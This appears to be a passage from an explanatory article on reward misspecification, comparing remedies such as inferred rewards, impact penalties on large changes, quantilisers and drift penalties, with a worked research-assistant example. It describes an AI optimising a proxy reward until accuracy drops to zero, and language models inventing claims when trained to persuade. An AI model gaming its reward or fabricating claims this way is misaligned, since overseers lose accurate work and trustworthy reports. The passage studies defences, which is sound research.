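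The method also helps with spurious features. In another test, two sensors always agreed in training, and the written reward relied on only one of them. The method accounted for the possibility that the other sensor might have been the one that mattered, so the robot went to a target that both sensors confirmed.

A robot that is cautious about everything new would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also assumes that the designer judged the training behaviour by everything she cares about. If the robot broke vases in training while she was watching only the switch, the method would wrongly treat her written reward as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases.

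### Adding a penalty on large changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under further assumptions, some changes to their model prevent the harm. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that anything that raises the reward also raises the true score. In the budget example, the assistant would still spend 8 hours checking, spend the other 12 searching, and score 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

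Their other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it rewards the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most value. This improves the true score if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the robot might be wasteful, the only way to guarantee that things don't get worse is to switch it off immediately.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person rewards the attributes where a unit of resources adds the most and the least value, while the robot holds the rest fixed. Neth objects that to do this, the person would have to measure every attribute, and would then hardly need a simplified objective.

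A less demanding combination is to train a reward that is insensitive to features the overseer doesn't care about and add a separate penalty on large changes. The best argument for combining them is that they can fail for different reasons. A learned reward inherits its evaluators' blind spots, and more ratings from the same people won't remove them. An impact penalty doesn't depend on what the evaluators noticed, so it can protect a feature they all missed, provided that the agent's description of the world includes it.

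Suppose the research assistant is still rewarded only for coverage, but with a penalty of half the square of any drop in accuracy below the starting level of 3. It now spends about 14 hours searching and 6 checking.

| Objective | Coverage | Accuracy | True score if the overseer cares about accuracy | True score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Coverage with the penalty | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 | 3.81 |

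The penalty lowers coverage by 0.44 points and prevents a loss of 2.58 points in accuracy. It is worthwhile if the chance that the overseer cares about accuracy is above the g/L threshold, which here is 0.44/2.58, or 17%. Below that, developers can stop applying the penalty to accuracy and keep it for everything else. If the chance starts at 50%, and an overseer who cared would notice and object half the time, three occasions without an objection would bring it below the threshold.

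The penalty has to measure the total change since the start. If the assistant loses 3 points of accuracy, the penalty is 4.5 points. Applying it separately to thirty steps that each lose 0.1 points would give a total penalty of only 0.15 points. Like any impact penalty, it also discourages large changes that people want.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation itself. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. It would be less likely to choose the one plan that gives up accuracy entirely, but it would also tend to miss the best plan when the reward is right.

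For written answers, the nearest equivalent to an impact penalty is the penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. But Wei and colleagues' models already invented about one claim per game before they were trained to persuade. Inventing another wouldn't take them far from the original model, so a drift penalty alone might do little to prevent it.
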